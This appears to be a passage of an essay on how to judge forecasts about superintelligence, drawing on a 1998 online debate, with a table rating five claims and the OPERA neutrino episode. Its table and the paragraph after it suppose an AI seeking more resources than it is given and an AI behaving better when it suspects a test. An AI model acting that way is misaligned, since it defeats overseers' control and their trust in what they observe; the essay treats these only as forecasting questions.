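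A forecaster should also check whether his reasoning would support a different conclusion equally well. For instance, some people expect a superintelligence to cooperate with us because cooperation has benefited humans. But humans cooperate partly because others can reward them or retaliate, and a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from us. The same history therefore also fits the prediction that it will cooperate only with its equals. If the forecaster can't rule out that prediction, he should assign it some probability.

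When forecasters decide how confident to be, they have to allow for every assumption that might fail, as well as for their own record and that of people like them. When the support is weak, they should usually give a wide range and not just a low probability. For example, a bad argument that a superintelligence will be kind leaves us about as uncertain as before, and isn't evidence that the superintelligence will be cruel.

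The criterion about early signs replaces falsifiability. A forecaster has to describe an observation that should make him less confident, but it doesn't have to refute his claim outright. Many people forget that if finding a sign would raise their confidence, looking properly and not finding it must lower it, even if only a little.

The last criterion addresses Leitl's complaint that a better forecast may help nobody, but it has no bearing on whether a claim is true. A well-supported claim that changes no decision is harmless, and people may enjoy discussing it. A claim that would change important decisions but has little support needs more research before anyone relies on it, unless a small precaution is already worth taking.

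### Whether anyone could validate the list

Leitl would probably have objected that nobody can know whether such a list of criteria works. He had told Hanson that people can't pick out the accurate predictions in advance, which is what the list is supposed to let them do. Testing the list would require comparing the accuracy of claims that met the criteria with the accuracy of claims that didn't, and nobody can do this for claims about the world after superintelligence.

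The objection is correct for some of the list, but other parts don't need that kind of test. A person whose probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100% has made a mistake whatever happens. It also follows from arithmetic that a forecaster's average score is best when his probabilities match the true frequencies.

People could test the other criteria by collecting several hundred predictions about the next ten years. Judges would need to grade each one against the criteria now, because it is easy to find fault with a prediction after it has failed. People could later check whether the predictions with higher grades came true more often or deserved their stated confidence. The record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein offers slight evidence in favour of claims that don't depend on a mind's psychology.

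Success on such a test wouldn't prove that the list works after the singularity, and one of the criteria could mislead forecasters. Writers in 1998 had good reason to warn against assuming that a superintelligence would resemble a person. But developers have since trained their most capable AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. If superintelligence comes from such systems, it may be more like us than those writers expected, and forecasters who ignored human psychology would have missed useful evidence.

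The list therefore gives us reasons to trust some claims more than others, but we can't use it to estimate how often the claims we trust will be right. Nobody has validated the sceptics' rule of ignoring all such claims either.

### Five claims compared

The table applies the criteria to five claims, assuming that somebody builds a superintelligence. The ranges are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could choose quite different ones for most of the claims.

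| Claim | Main assumptions | Works for minds unlike ours? | Rivals excluded? | Reasonable range | Early sign against it | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No signal outruns light** | Relativity holds, and no message can reach its sender's past | Yes | Nearly all | Above 99% | A repeatable experiment in which a signal arrives too soon | Whether to agree on rules for space before the first launch |
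| **It will expand through space** | Some agent wants to expand, and nobody can stop it | Mostly | Partly: all such minds might prefer to stay small | 40–90% | Powerful agents agree to limit their growth and keep to it | When to settle property rights in space |
| **It will seek more resources than it is given** | More resources would serve its goals better than the alternatives would | Mostly | Partly: its makers might give it goals with limits | 50–95% | More capable AI systems leave useful resources alone even when nobody is watching | How much access to give AI systems |
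| **It will be moral** | It will know what is right and want to do it | No | No: it might know and not care | 5–80% | AI systems that judge moral questions well still behave badly when it pays | How much to spend on safeguards |
| **What its art will be like** | It will make art, for reasons like ours | No | No | None worth giving | None that anyone has proposed | None |

The claim about light has already survived apparent evidence against it. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from Geneva to a laboratory in central Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Most physicists suspected an error but took the result seriously enough to look for one. The following year, the team traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical cable. A forecaster should have become slightly less confident in the limit after the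 initial report, then more confident again once the team found the fault.

The range for expansion is slightly lower than the range for resource-seeking because going into space is only one way to get more resources. Both ranges are wide because there is no agreed way to count possible goals, and developers will not choose goals at random. The early signs are also imperfect, because an AI system that leaves resources alone today may just be unable to use them, and one that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

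Speculation about posthuman art does worst by this standard. Vinge guessed that posthumans' early art would feel new to them, which may well be true but doesn't tell us what the art would be like. We can't list the possible styles, so a forecaster who gave them probabilities would be making up both the list and the numbers. People can still enjoy this speculation, and Leitl's word "entertainment" seems right for it.

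The range for morality is much wider than the others, but it concerns the most important question. On 15 July, the day before Hanson challenged him, Clemmensen wrote that there was no reason to predict that a superintelligence would be hostile, benevolent or indifferent to humanity. He hoped for benevolence and thought the potential benefit was worth the risk, but he couldn't judge that without some idea of the odds. For example, if he thought any other outcome would be nine times as bad as benevolence would be good, the risk was worth taking only if benevolence had a probability above 90%.
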